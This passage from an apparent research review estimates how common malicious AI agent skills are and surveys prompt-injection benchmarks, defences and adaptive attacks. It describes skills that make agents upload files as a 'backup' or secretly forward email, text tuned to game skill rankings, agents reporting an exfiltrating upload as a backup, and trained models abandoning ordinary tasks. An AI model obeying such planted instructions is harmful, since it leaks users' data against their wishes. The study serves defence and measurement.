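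The researchers then ran all 4,287 skills in sandboxes that recorded network connections and file access and contained fake access keys as bait. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs and a limit of 60 seconds. Of these, 762 showed at least one warning sign, such as sending a fake key to an outside server or contacting an address that the documentation did not mention.

Finally, two researchers separately reviewed the 762 skills, comparing each skill's documentation with what the skill had done. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both thought it was at least probably malicious and the evidence pointed to intentional abuse rather than a bug. That left 157. Most of the 605 they rejected were harmless tools with security functions, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

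Few of the 157 skills are likely to be false alarms after so many checks, and the two sites later removed or delisted all 157. The paper also reports a precision of 99.6%, but this adds little evidence because the researchers took the malicious half of their test set from the same 157 skills.

### What the malicious skills contained

Liu and colleagues labelled 632 harmful elements in the 157 skills, about four per skill. SKILL.md files held 84.2% of them and scripts only 8.5%. Besides instructions meant to persuade the model, a SKILL.md file can contain a command that downloads and runs a program. The researchers classed only 33.1% of the 632 elements as attacks through instructions, so at least 323 of the 532 elements in SKILL.md files were of other kinds.

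The paper divides most of the skills into two types. "Data thieves" (70.1%) downloaded and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions. "Agent hijackers" (10.2%) overrode the instructions without downloading code. One hijacker, an email skill, had the agent secretly copy messages to the attacker and forbade it to ask the user's permission. Eight skills used both methods and 23 used neither.

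These percentages partly reflect the work of a single attacker. The brand impersonator who made 54.1% of the malicious skills built all 85 from one template, and 83 of them both collected credentials and ran outside code, compared with five of the other 72 skills. If all 85 were data thieves, that type would make up 35% of the other 72.

At least one of the 157 skills, Full Upload Injected PPTX, may be a demonstration, though the paper counts it as an attack. It copies a legitimate presentation skill almost word for word and adds three lines that make the agent upload the user's files as a "backup". Its name and its resemblance to the backup example used by Schmotz and colleagues suggest that a researcher may have put it on GitHub, where the marketplace's crawler found it.

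### Skills that did nothing for 60 seconds

Liu and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills they had not confirmed as malicious, to estimate how many malicious skills they had missed. They classed 4.9% as legitimate security tools and 1.9% as attacks that had escaped detection because they needed more than one session to work. The remaining 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the 60-second run. Such a trigger might depend on the date, or on whether the skill is running on a company's live server.

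If the same proportion holds for all the unconfirmed skills, and every skill with such a trigger is malicious, the prevalence is much higher:

0.932 × 4,130 ≈ 3,849 skills with unfired triggers

(157 + 3,849) ÷ 98,380 ≈ 4.1%

The paper does not claim that all these skills are malicious. It calls them "dormant triggers" in the main text, and both "dormant malware" and "potential threats" in an appendix. It uses "truly missed malicious" only for the 1.9%, or about 78 skills across the whole group. Adding only those brings the total to 235 malicious skills, or 0.24%.

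There are good reasons to doubt the 4.1% figure. Harmless skills can have triggers too. For example, a skill for releasing software may do nothing until it reaches the right server. The sample is also hard to reconcile with the earlier review. Most of the 605 skills that the reviewers had rejected were harmless tools, and these alone would make up more than 7% of the unconfirmed group, compared with 4.9% of the sample. Chance could explain some of the difference, but the researchers may also have classed some harmless tools as dormant.

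The 4.1% figure is not an upper limit either. The other 94,093 skills matched none of the patterns, and the researchers ran only a small sample of them, to find harmless examples for their test set. The rest could include a kind of attack the researchers had not seen before. The true figure for these two sites in January was therefore probably above 0.16%, but the study does not show by how much.

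### ClawHub in early February

Estimates for ClawHub were much higher. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted up to 3 February. They found at least one security issue in 36.8% of the skills and a critical issue in 13.4%. They manually confirmed that 76 skills (1.9%) were malicious.

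The 36.8% figure is a poor measure of malice. The most common issue, found in 17.7% of the skills, was fetching third-party content, which could expose an agent to prompt injection. A skill that summarises web pages has to fetch such content. The critical issues were apparent prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads. The team did not have time to review every flagged skill, so 76 is a minimum.

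Koi's audit, at almost the same time, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 11.9%. This differs from Snyk's 1.9% probably more because of how many skills each team reviewed than because they disagreed about which were malicious. All but six of the skills Koi found belonged to ClawHavoc and used nearly identical tactics, so a researcher who understood one could quickly recognise the others. Snyk named eight confirmed malicious skills that were still available when it published, and four of those names also appear in Koi's list. The 13.4% of skills with a critical issue may also include much of ClawHavoc.

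Koi's count had more than doubled by 16 February, but the share had fallen to 7.7% because ClawHub was growing even faster.

The highest estimate, about 17%, also comes from the first week of February. *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?*, by the antivirus company Bitdefender, gives it as the share of analysed OpenClaw skills that showed malicious behaviour. Bitdefender found that attackers often republished the same skill under a slightly different name. It also traced scripts and malware to a server that Koi had connected to ClawHavoc, so its estimate and Koi's at least partly describe the same campaign.

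### Declared and actual behaviour

Another way to look for malicious skills is to check whether they do things their authors have not disclosed. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* did this for all 49,943 skills listed in OpenClaw's registry in early 2026. It compared two lists for each skill, both based on a fixed set of 29 capabilities such as reading a file or sending data over a network.

The first list contains what the skill's author declares. Software reads the structured parts of the skill's header, and a language model reads the written descriptions. The second list contains what the skill appears to do. Software traces how data moves through the skill's scripts, and a language model reads its instructions. The models must quote the passage that supports each capability they report. A mismatch can be an undeclared capability or a declared permission that the skill never uses. Unused permissions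 are almost always harmless leftovers from a template.

At least one mismatch appeared in 80.0% of the skills. Unit 42 sorted 163,754 of the 250,706 mismatches by likely cause, using fixed rules for about two-thirds of cases and a language model for the rest. Unit 42 attributed 81.1% of the sorted mismatches to developer oversight, most often documentation errors, and 18.9% to hostile intent. The 18.9% is a share of mismatches, so it does not mean that 18.9% of skills were malicious.

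Counting skills instead, Unit 42 found that 5.0% had multi-stage chains, in which capabilities that each look harmless combine into an attack. In the most typical chain, a skill reads a secret and sends it to an outside server. Another 16.8% had apparently hostile mismatches that did not form a chain.

Unit 42 never ran the skills and describes the flagged ones as candidates for review, so its 5.0% is more comparable to the 4.4% that Liu and colleagues first flagged than to their final 0.16%. Testing and review confirmed only 3.7% of the skills Liu and colleagues flagged as malicious. If the same were true of Unit 42's 2,490, about 90 would be malicious, or 0.18% of the registry. The real number could well be higher, because Unit 42 looked for chains of suspicious steps, which are stronger evidence than a single pattern.

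Unit 42's results also weaken Liu and colleagues' recommendation to compare documentation with behaviour. Liu and colleagues consider this the most productive way to detect malicious skills, because 73.2% of those they confirmed had capabilities that nobody could have inferred from the description. Honest developers often forget to mention what a skill does, even if, as Liu and colleagues argue, they have no reason to hide it. The two teams defined a mismatch differently, so the 73.2% is not directly comparable with Unit 42's 80.0%, but undisclosed capabilities are clearly too common to prove malice on their own.

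### Larger and later collections

The largest count is from the antivirus company ESET (2026), which analysed 900,000 skills from popular repositories between March and May. It judged 25,000 suspicious (2.8%) and more than 3,000 malicious (about 0.3%). Some of its examples of malicious skills use Mimikatz, a program for extracting Windows passwords. Both security testers and criminals use Mimikatz, so the result depends partly on how ESET told them apart.

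VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to the company's file-checking service. VirusTotal classed 6,637 (18.5%) as malicious, a higher share than any of the estimates for a marketplace. People often submit a file because they already suspect it, so this collection may contain a far higher share of malicious skills than a random selection would. Some of the skills the paper describes are proofs of concept with harmless or placeholder commands.

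The VirusTotal study is more useful for what it shows about the malicious skills themselves. Of these, 62% contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in plain language. Just 90 had instructions hidden from human reviewers by one of the three methods the company checked for. In most cases, someone who read the files could have seen the harmful part, though it might have looked routine.

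*ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, has even more data about ClawHub. It covers the latest versions of 67,453 public skills, with the registry's verdict on each and the evidence from three kinds of scanner. The team chose not to estimate prevalence, which is sensible because a scanner's verdict does not confirm that a skill is malicious.

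| Source | Marketplace or collection | Date (2026) | What counted as malicious | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP | January | Intentional abuse | Pattern search, sandbox run, two reviewers | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub | To 3 February | Harmful content confirmed by hand | Automated scan, then review of some flagged skills | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) |
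| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub | To 3 February | Any critical issue (not necessarily malicious) | Automated scan | 534 of 3,984 (13.4%) |
| Koi | ClawHub | Early February | Attack validated by a researcher | Audit of every skill | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) |
| Koi | ClawHub | 16 February | Skill that Koi judged malicious | Continued scanning | 824 of over 10,700 (7.7%) |
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills | First week of February | "Malicious behavior" | Company analysis | About 17% |
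| Unit 42 | OpenClaw's registry | Early in the year | Predicted multi-stage attack (unconfirmed) | Comparison of declared and actual behaviour, without running the skill | 2,490 of 49,943 (5.0%) |
| ESET | Popular repositories | March to May | Skill that ESET judged malicious | Company analysis | Over 3,000 of 900,000 (0.3%) |
| VirusTotal | Skills submitted for checking | Published in October | Harmful code or instructions | Automated analysis | 6,637 of 35,878 (18.5%) |

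### Why the figures differ

Even within one collection, the number of malicious skills depends heavily on the definition. Liu and colleagues flagged 27 times as many skills as they confirmed to be malicious. Snyk's team found issues in 19 times as many skills as it confirmed, and Unit 42 found 16 times as many skills with a mismatch as with an attack chain. Broad definitions also explain the high figures from older scans. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, that flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, and a Cisco scanner that rated 10.7% as critical. Neither established that the skills were intended to cause harm.

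Among the figures that try to measure malice, the choice of collection matters more. The two lowest, 0.16% and 0.3%, come from very large collections drawn from many repositories. ClawHub was small in early February and let almost anyone publish, while SkillsMP's two-star minimum may have kept out some accounts created just for an attack. Snyk's team also scanned the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh and found no critical issues, whereas 13.4% of all ClawHub skills had them.

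A few accounts can determine the result for a small marketplace. The 314 malicious skills that VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) traced to one account were equivalent to 11% of the marketplace that Koi audited. Without the ClawHavoc skills, Koi's figure would be 6 of 2,522, or 0.24%, which happens to match the figure for Liu and colleagues' collection after adding the attacks they missed. Without the brand impersonator, Liu and colleagues' original figure would fall from 0.16% to 0.07%.

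Whether to count the copies depends on the purpose. Someone who picked a skill at random from ClawHub in early February had about a one in eight chance of getting a malicious one, and each copy added to that risk. The number of copies is little help to a marketplace estimating how many attackers it faces, since banning one account could remove hundreds of skills. Snyk's team counted a malicious skill again each time someone republished it under another name or account, and found one party responsible for more than 40.

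The measured share also depends on the date of the audit. The ClawHub audits took place at the height of ClawHavoc, before the marketplace introduced screening. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) describes four checks: a search for dangerous code, a search for signs of prompt injection, an assessment by a language model, and a scan by VirusTotal. Tencent judged that these could block attacks as crude as ClawHavoc, though some harmful skills still got through. ESET found that malicious skills elsewhere increased fivefold between March and May, according to Lagonsin's *ESET warns of AI abuse & quishing surge in attacks* (2026). The number of published skills was also rising quickly, so the malicious share may have grown less.

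A raw count can therefore seem alarming or trivial depending on the size of the marketplace. Pogorelec reported in November that Acronis had counted 575 malicious OpenClaw skills. That would have been 20% of ClawHub when Koi first audited it, but less than 1% of its 68,096 listings in July. Even an accurate count can be out of date within a day. ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms* warns that a developer can make a harmless skill malicious for a day and then change it back before anyone notices.

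The best-supported estimate for large public collections in the first half of 2026 is a few malicious skills per thousand. It is based mainly on Liu and colleagues' confirmed cases and ESET's much larger count, and it could be too low if many of the dormant triggers were real attacks. Koi's figure of 11.9% is also credible, but only for ClawHub during one unusually bad week. Neither figure can safely be applied to the marketplaces of December 2026, which are many times larger and have changed their screening.

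### The number of people harmed

Counts of malicious skills don't measure how many people those skills harmed, because a skill that nobody installed counts the same as one with thousands of users. An attacker who uploads 300 copies of a malicious skill may reach fewer people than one who compromises a single popular skill.

Download figures only partly fill this gap. Snyk's team saw malicious skills with substantial download counts before ClawHub removed them, but warns that attackers can inflate those counts. TechRadar reported 1.7 million installs for one family of cloned skills, but that is not a count of victims. Even a user who installed a malicious version may escape harm if the agent never loads the skill or its trigger never fires.

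Some victims never install a malicious skill themselves. The email skill found by Liu and colleagues made the user's agent copy messages to an attacker, and the user's correspondents had no way of knowing. A marketplace's download records don't show such losses. Measuring them would require evidence from the affected machines or the attackers' servers, and none of these studies reports how many people lost data or money.

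## Tests of how often agents obey planted instructions

To measure how often an attack works, researchers give an agent an ordinary task and plant an instruction in something it will read while doing it. They check whether the agent followed the planted instruction and whether it finished the user's task. The second check matters because an agent that stopped working whenever it read something suspicious would never obey an attacker, but it would also often fail to do what the user wanted.

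Repeating this over many tasks gives an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Published rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, where the instruction is, and above all how hard the attacker tries.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Researchers still use a benchmark from 2024 for much of this work. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings: an office with email, a calendar and cloud storage; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each contains invented data and tools that can read or change it. There are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising a day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending the user's money to the attacker's account. The researchers paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting:

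(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 cases

The attacker can write only in places an outsider could realistically reach, such as the body of an email. The researchers listed the tool calls each task requires, which helped them put the planted instruction where the agent would read it.

Ordinary code determines the outcome by comparing the data before and after the run, for example by checking whether money left the account. Some other benchmarks use a language model as the judge, but an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

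AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is met. An agent that reads a bill containing planted instructions and then does nothing has resisted the attack, but its utility under attack falls because it has not completed the user's task.

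In the first tests, even the best models completed less than 66% of the tasks with no attack present. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases, and adding a detector for injected prompts cut this to 8%. Attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which describes a version of the tests with over 900 combinations, notes a check for this problem that gives the model each attacker goal as an ordinary request to see whether it can do it at all.

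A later benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties, according to *StepGuard* (2026). It is closer to the problem with skills because an agent that ignores everything outsiders write should do badly on it.

### Instructions planted in skills

Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) attacked skills in the same month that Anthropic introduced them. In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, they added a line to Anthropic's own skill for editing PowerPoint files, saying to run a backup script after each edit. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server.

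They then asked Claude Code to change a slide. When it requested permission to run Python commands, they chose the option not to be asked again. This approved a type of command, whatever its purpose, so it also covered the script. Claude Code uploaded the file without asking again and reported that it had made a backup.

Claude's web interface blocked the upload because it restricted outgoing network traffic. The researchers instead got Claude to show the user a link containing a password from the last slide. Opening the link would leak the password. They demonstrated this on a single skill and reported no success rate.

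In February 2026, Schmotz and colleagues followed it with SKILL-INJECT, a benchmark of 202 cases. Each case pairs a task with an instruction planted in one of 23 skills, for work such as document editing, payments and healthcare. The team tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in each company's own coding agent.

The benchmark separates instructions that are plainly harmful from those that are harmful only in some contexts. The first group has 30 instructions in 76 cases. One is to encrypt the user's documents, send the password to the attacker and delete the originals, as ransomware does. No user would want this, so an agent should always refuse. The second group has 41 instructions in 126 cases, including the backup example, which is harmless if the user's employer runs the server.

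The table gives results for the plainly harmful instructions. For the last column, the researchers tried each instruction five times, varying the skill, the task and the instruction's position in the file.

| Model | Obeyed in a single run | Obeyed in at least one of five varied runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 27.8% |
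| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 77.8% |

The two columns are only roughly comparable because the tests used different sets of instructions and different language models as judges. Still, the differences between models are large. Haiku 4.5 obeyed least often in a single run, and Opus 4.5 obeyed least often over five runs. GPT-5.2-Codex obeyed more than twice as often as GPT-5.2 in both columns.

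Agents obeyed the context-dependent instructions more often, from 41.0% of the time for Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are harder to interpret because an agent that makes a backup when an installed skill asks for one may be doing its job, and nothing in the basic test indicated otherwise.

The researchers therefore repeated the cases with a policy in the system prompt that either allowed or prohibited the action. Averaged over GPT-5.2-Codex, Opus 4.5 and a small GPT-5.1 model, agents obeyed 46.8% of the time with no policy and 26.1% with a prohibition. The 26.1% is the stronger evidence of a security failure, because the system prompt had ruled out the action. When the policy explicitly allowed the action, the average was 43.1%, slightly lower than with no policy. Mentioning the action in a policy evidently made these models less likely to take it, but they did not reliably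 apply the policy.

Attacks succeeded more often when they used the other parts of a skill. Moving the harmful step into a script raised the success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% for context-dependent instructions and from 53.7% to 62.8% for plainly harmful ones, often because the model ran the script without reading it. Adding a sentence to the skill's description, which the agent reads before it sees the user's request, raised the average success rate for the same three models from 38.7% to 52.8%. It also cancelled most of the benefit of a prohibition.

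All these models date from 2025 or early 2026, so the rates are not a guide to current models. The attacks were also simple, and Schmotz and colleagues expect that a real attacker who tuned an instruction to one task and one agent could do much better.

### Getting an agent to choose a skill

SKILL-INJECT starts with the malicious skill already installed. On a marketplace, an attacker must first get an agent to find the skill, then to choose it over competing skills. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) tested both steps by changing only the text of 100 real skills from ClawHub, 20 in each of five categories.

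Many marketplaces rank skills by turning the search query and each skill's text into lists of numbers and measuring how close the lists are. The researchers used an automated search to find a short addition to SKILL.md, about 1% of its length, that moved a skill closer to a query such as "email". When an OpenAI model did the ranking, the altered skill scored higher than the original 86% of the time. It placed in the top ten in 80% of cases and in the top three in 56%.

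The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because each altered skill competed with only the top 20 skills in its category, and one placed at random would reach the top ten about half the time. The top-three result is better evidence, since a skill placed at random would reach the top three only about 15% of the time. An attacker who could not query the ranking model and tuned the text on a different one did much worse, reaching the top ten only about half the time in some tests.

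Real marketplaces also rank skills by popularity, so the researchers imitated ClawHub's ranking, which combines matching words, similarity and downloads. An altered skill with an average number of downloads beat the baseline in 74% of cases. An altered skill with no downloads initially won 94% of its comparisons with newly published skills, but only 40% an hour later, as the newly published skills gained downloads.

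In the second step, an agent had to choose between an original skill and a copy that did exactly the same thing. The copy's description had one extra sentence that exaggerated the skill's abilities, urged the agent to use it, or called it well maintained or trustworthy. Each of four models made 2,000 choices. Overall, they picked the copy 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

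The agents had no evidence for the added claims but usually acted on them anyway. The original description had no extra sentence, so the test can't separate the effect of the claim from the effect of a longer description. The copies were harmless, so the test measures only which skill an agent picks. An attacker would still need the agent to obey the instructions inside the skill.

### Training models to resist

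Developers use several training methods to make models ignore planted instructions. In each, they show the model an attack and adjust it towards the correct response, but the methods differ in which response counts as correct.

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. They generated examples in which a lower-ranked text, such as a web page, conflicted with a higher-ranked one, such as the developer's instructions. They trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. Where the two texts agreed, they trained it to follow both. The ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec builds on the same idea.

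StruQ, another method from 2024, marks the instructions and the data with reserved tokens, and ordinary software removes those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. The markers do nothing until the model learns what they mean. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe this step as supervised fine-tuning, which for an agent means minimising

−Σ log π(*a*ₜ | *H*′ₜ)

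Here *H*′ₜ is the context at step *t* with an attack in it, *a*ₜ is the action the model took at that step without the attack, and π is the probability the model now gives that action. Minimising the sum makes the model more likely to act as it would without the attack.

SecAlign also separates the two channels, but it trains the model on pairs of responses to the same input containing a planted instruction. One response does what the user wanted and the other obeys the attacker. Training raises the probability of the first relative to the second.

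Reinforcement learning lets the agent work through an attacked task in its own way and scores the result. In the version that He and colleagues tested, the reward is

*r* = *U* × (1 − *A*)

where *U* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and *A* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. The agent earns the reward only when it does the first without the second. It gets zero both for obeying the attacker and for giving up, so the score alone can't tell it which mistake it made.

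Models that resist planted instructions often complete fewer ordinary tasks. He et al. trained two small open models on attacks and then gave them AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. Supervised training cut the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B completed from 61.9% to between 49.5% and 53.6%, and cut Llama-8B's share from 40.2% to about 16%. Reinforcement learning reduced completion less, to between 54.6% and 60.8% for Qwen3-4B and between 25.8% and 29.9% for Llama-8B. The models may have learned to abandon a task whenever a document contained something phrased as a command.

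Schmotz and colleagues point out that the instruction hierarchy and the SecAlign method are poorly suited to skills, because the agent is meant to follow a skill's instructions.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most defences looked strong when their designers tested them against a fixed list of known attacks. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tried to break 12 of them with adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises to suit the particular defence (Nasr, Carlini et al., *The Attacker Moves Second*). In a simple loop, a program proposed attacks, ran them, scored the results and used the best to produce the next batch. The team also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

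They broke most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences mainly target jailbreaks, and the other ten are in the table.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off outside text with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
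| StruQ | Supervised training with marked channels | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Preference training with marked channels | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a secret dummy task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

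Fixed attacks from AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and Meta SecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate against it. These figures were accurate for the attacks used, but they were almost no guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded in every scenario.

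The study shows that the defences can fail, but the team deliberately allowed itself a large amount of computing power and did not try to measure the resources an attack needs. When attacking the detectors, its program also received their confidence scores, which an outsider might not have. For StruQ, the goal was only to make the model print a chosen phrase. The team tested different defences on different tasks, so the rates cannot be used to rank them.

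Nasr and colleagues think that training on a fixed set of attacks repeats an old mistake from image recognition. Image models trained to resist one set of doctored pictures soon failed on new ones. The methods that lasted generated new attacks throughout training.

### Whether more training attacks help

Developers can generate attacks automatically, but He and colleagues reported in November 2026 that a larger collection of attacks does not always make a model safer. They used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each of which trains one language model to write attacks on another. PISmith succeeded against Qwen3-4B on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% of the tasks and produced 4,282.

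The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack absent from the training data. The table gives the worst of the three results, out of 40 tasks, and the results for Llama-8B.

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 hijacked (27.5%) | 19 hijacked (47.5%) |
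| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 hijacked (15.0%) | 5 hijacked (12.5%) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 hijacked (25.0%) | 11 hijacked (27.5%) |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 hijacked (15.0%) | 8 hijacked (20.0%) |

Training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, which Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, summarises as the larger collection losing. The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests, because two of the three differences are only one or two tasks. Both are for Llama-8B, where PISmith's collection was just 7% larger. For Qwen3-4B, where it was 67% larger, PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent by eight tasks in one comparison and the stronger agent in the other. The finding therefore depends mainly on that eight-task gap. The comparisons are also only between two collections of attacks, so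 they do not show that training made any agent worse than having no training.

The proposed explanation is still plausible. Once an attack-writing program finds a method that works, it earns its reward by repeating it. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording, so rephrasing the same attack can count as variety. The agent then trains on thousands of versions of a few attacks and remains vulnerable to others.

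He and colleagues tested this by having a language model describe the strategy behind each attack and then reducing the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. Another model graded how well the list explained a set of attacks from elsewhere, and they converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. For attacks on Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early.

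Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack-writing program an extra reward when an attack works and the list doesn't already explain it. Its score reached about 0.60. PIPETTE then trains the agent to consider whether each action serves the user's task, adding feedback on individual words to the overall score for each attempt. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way, according to Zorz. Attackers who revised their attempts about 250 times hijacked up to 10% of the 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because simple attacks already worked on them. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after the training, up from 61.86%.

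This result is much better than those of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, but it comes from the designers' own tests. In the experiments that compared the two collections, a small model with four billion parameters revised the attacks. A stronger attacker, or a few hundred people, might find more attacks that work.

### From one attempt to a hundred

A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and the attacker can try 100 times. If the attempts are independent, all 100 fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is

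1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, the chance would be about 10%.

Repeated attempts on one agent tend to fail for the same reason, which keeps the overall chance of success below what the formula for independent attempts predicts. In an extreme case, 1% of tasks have a weakness that every attempt exploits and the other 99% have none, so an attacker who tries one task chosen at random 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. Most real cases are less extreme. An attacker who learns from each failure raises the overall chance, because later attempts are better.

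VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 79% and 200 would have made success practically certain, so some scenarios evidently resisted almost everything the attacker tried. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

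An attacker who sends one message to each of 10,000 users, with a 1% success rate, gets about 100 victims on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all the users have the same model, the attempts may tend to succeed or fail together, because an attack that works on one copy is more likely to work on the others.

### Results for newer Claude models

AI companies publish many of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's results improved sharply during 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of one Anthropic system card, compares Opus 4.6 with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, quotes coding figures from the Claude Fable 5 card, and The Decoder covers the results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July.

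| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Using a computer, one attempt | Opus 4.6: 17.8% | Mythos Preview: 0.43% |
| Using a browser, without safeguards | Opus 4.6: 80.41% | Mythos Preview: 0.68% |
| Coding, adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Fable 5: 0.41% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, after 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |

Gray Swan is an outside security company, so its benchmark is a useful check on Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on the benchmark, and Opus 5 later did better. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to hijack on AgentDojo, but that no longer has to be the case.

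Each rate applies only to its own test, so a low rate in a coding test doesn't predict a low rate in a browser. Opus 4.6 scored 17.8% or 80.41% in the table, but VentureBeat reports that it scored 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers don't choose at random, so a determined one could have a higher success rate.

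These results may not apply to later models or to other companies' models. Anthropic released an upgraded model in November, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The results also provide little evidence about skills, since a model could ignore every instruction planted in a web page and still upload a user's slides because a skill described the upload as a backup.

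### What a lower rate is worth

OpenAI doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved, but it and other laboratories keep training models to resist it. They argue that security rarely requires certainty. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds only up to a set limit.

Part of the benefit of a lower success rate is that attackers need more attempts. An attacker with many separate targets needs about six attempts for each success at a rate of 17.8%, and about 230 at 0.43%. Some attacks would stop being profitable, and the extra attempts would give defenders more chances to notice. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at the laboratories, still consider the detectors they broke useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a larger defence.

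Lower rates also protect people when attackers keep trying, even if no one has proved that the model is safe. If a million agents read the same poisoned page, cutting the rate from 17.8% to 0.43% would reduce the expected number of hijacked agents from 178,000 to 4,300.

But 4,300 hijacked agents could still do a lot of damage, and the reduction is only as reliable as the test behind it. Meta SecAlign's rate rose from 2% to 96% when the attacker adapted. A low rate also helps least where a single success would be intolerable, such as when an agent can empty a company's bank account or publish software under the company's name, because an attacker can make hundreds of attempts.

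The laboratories' argument is therefore strongest for widespread attacks that do limited harm to each victim. It is weaker for malicious skills, because the attacker publishes the skill once and gets a new attempt each time an agent loads it. A user who runs the same skill every day for months gives the attacker many attempts.

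## Tests of skill scanners

A scanner inspects a skill before an agent loads it, so one correct alarm can prevent every attack that would have followed. A false alarm can keep a useful skill off a marketplace or lead users to ignore warnings. A fair test therefore measures both the share of malicious skills a scanner catches and the share of harmless skills it flags, called the false-alarm rate.

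### How scanners inspect a skill

The simplest scanners compare a skill's files with a list of known patterns, such as the signature of a known virus or a command that downloads a program and runs it. VirusTotal does this by checking files with about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. Pattern matching is fast. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) timed several scanners, and the version of Cisco's that uses only fixed rules took at most 0.3 seconds per skill. But the list contains only patterns that someone has already seen, and pattern matching works poorly on ordinary prose.

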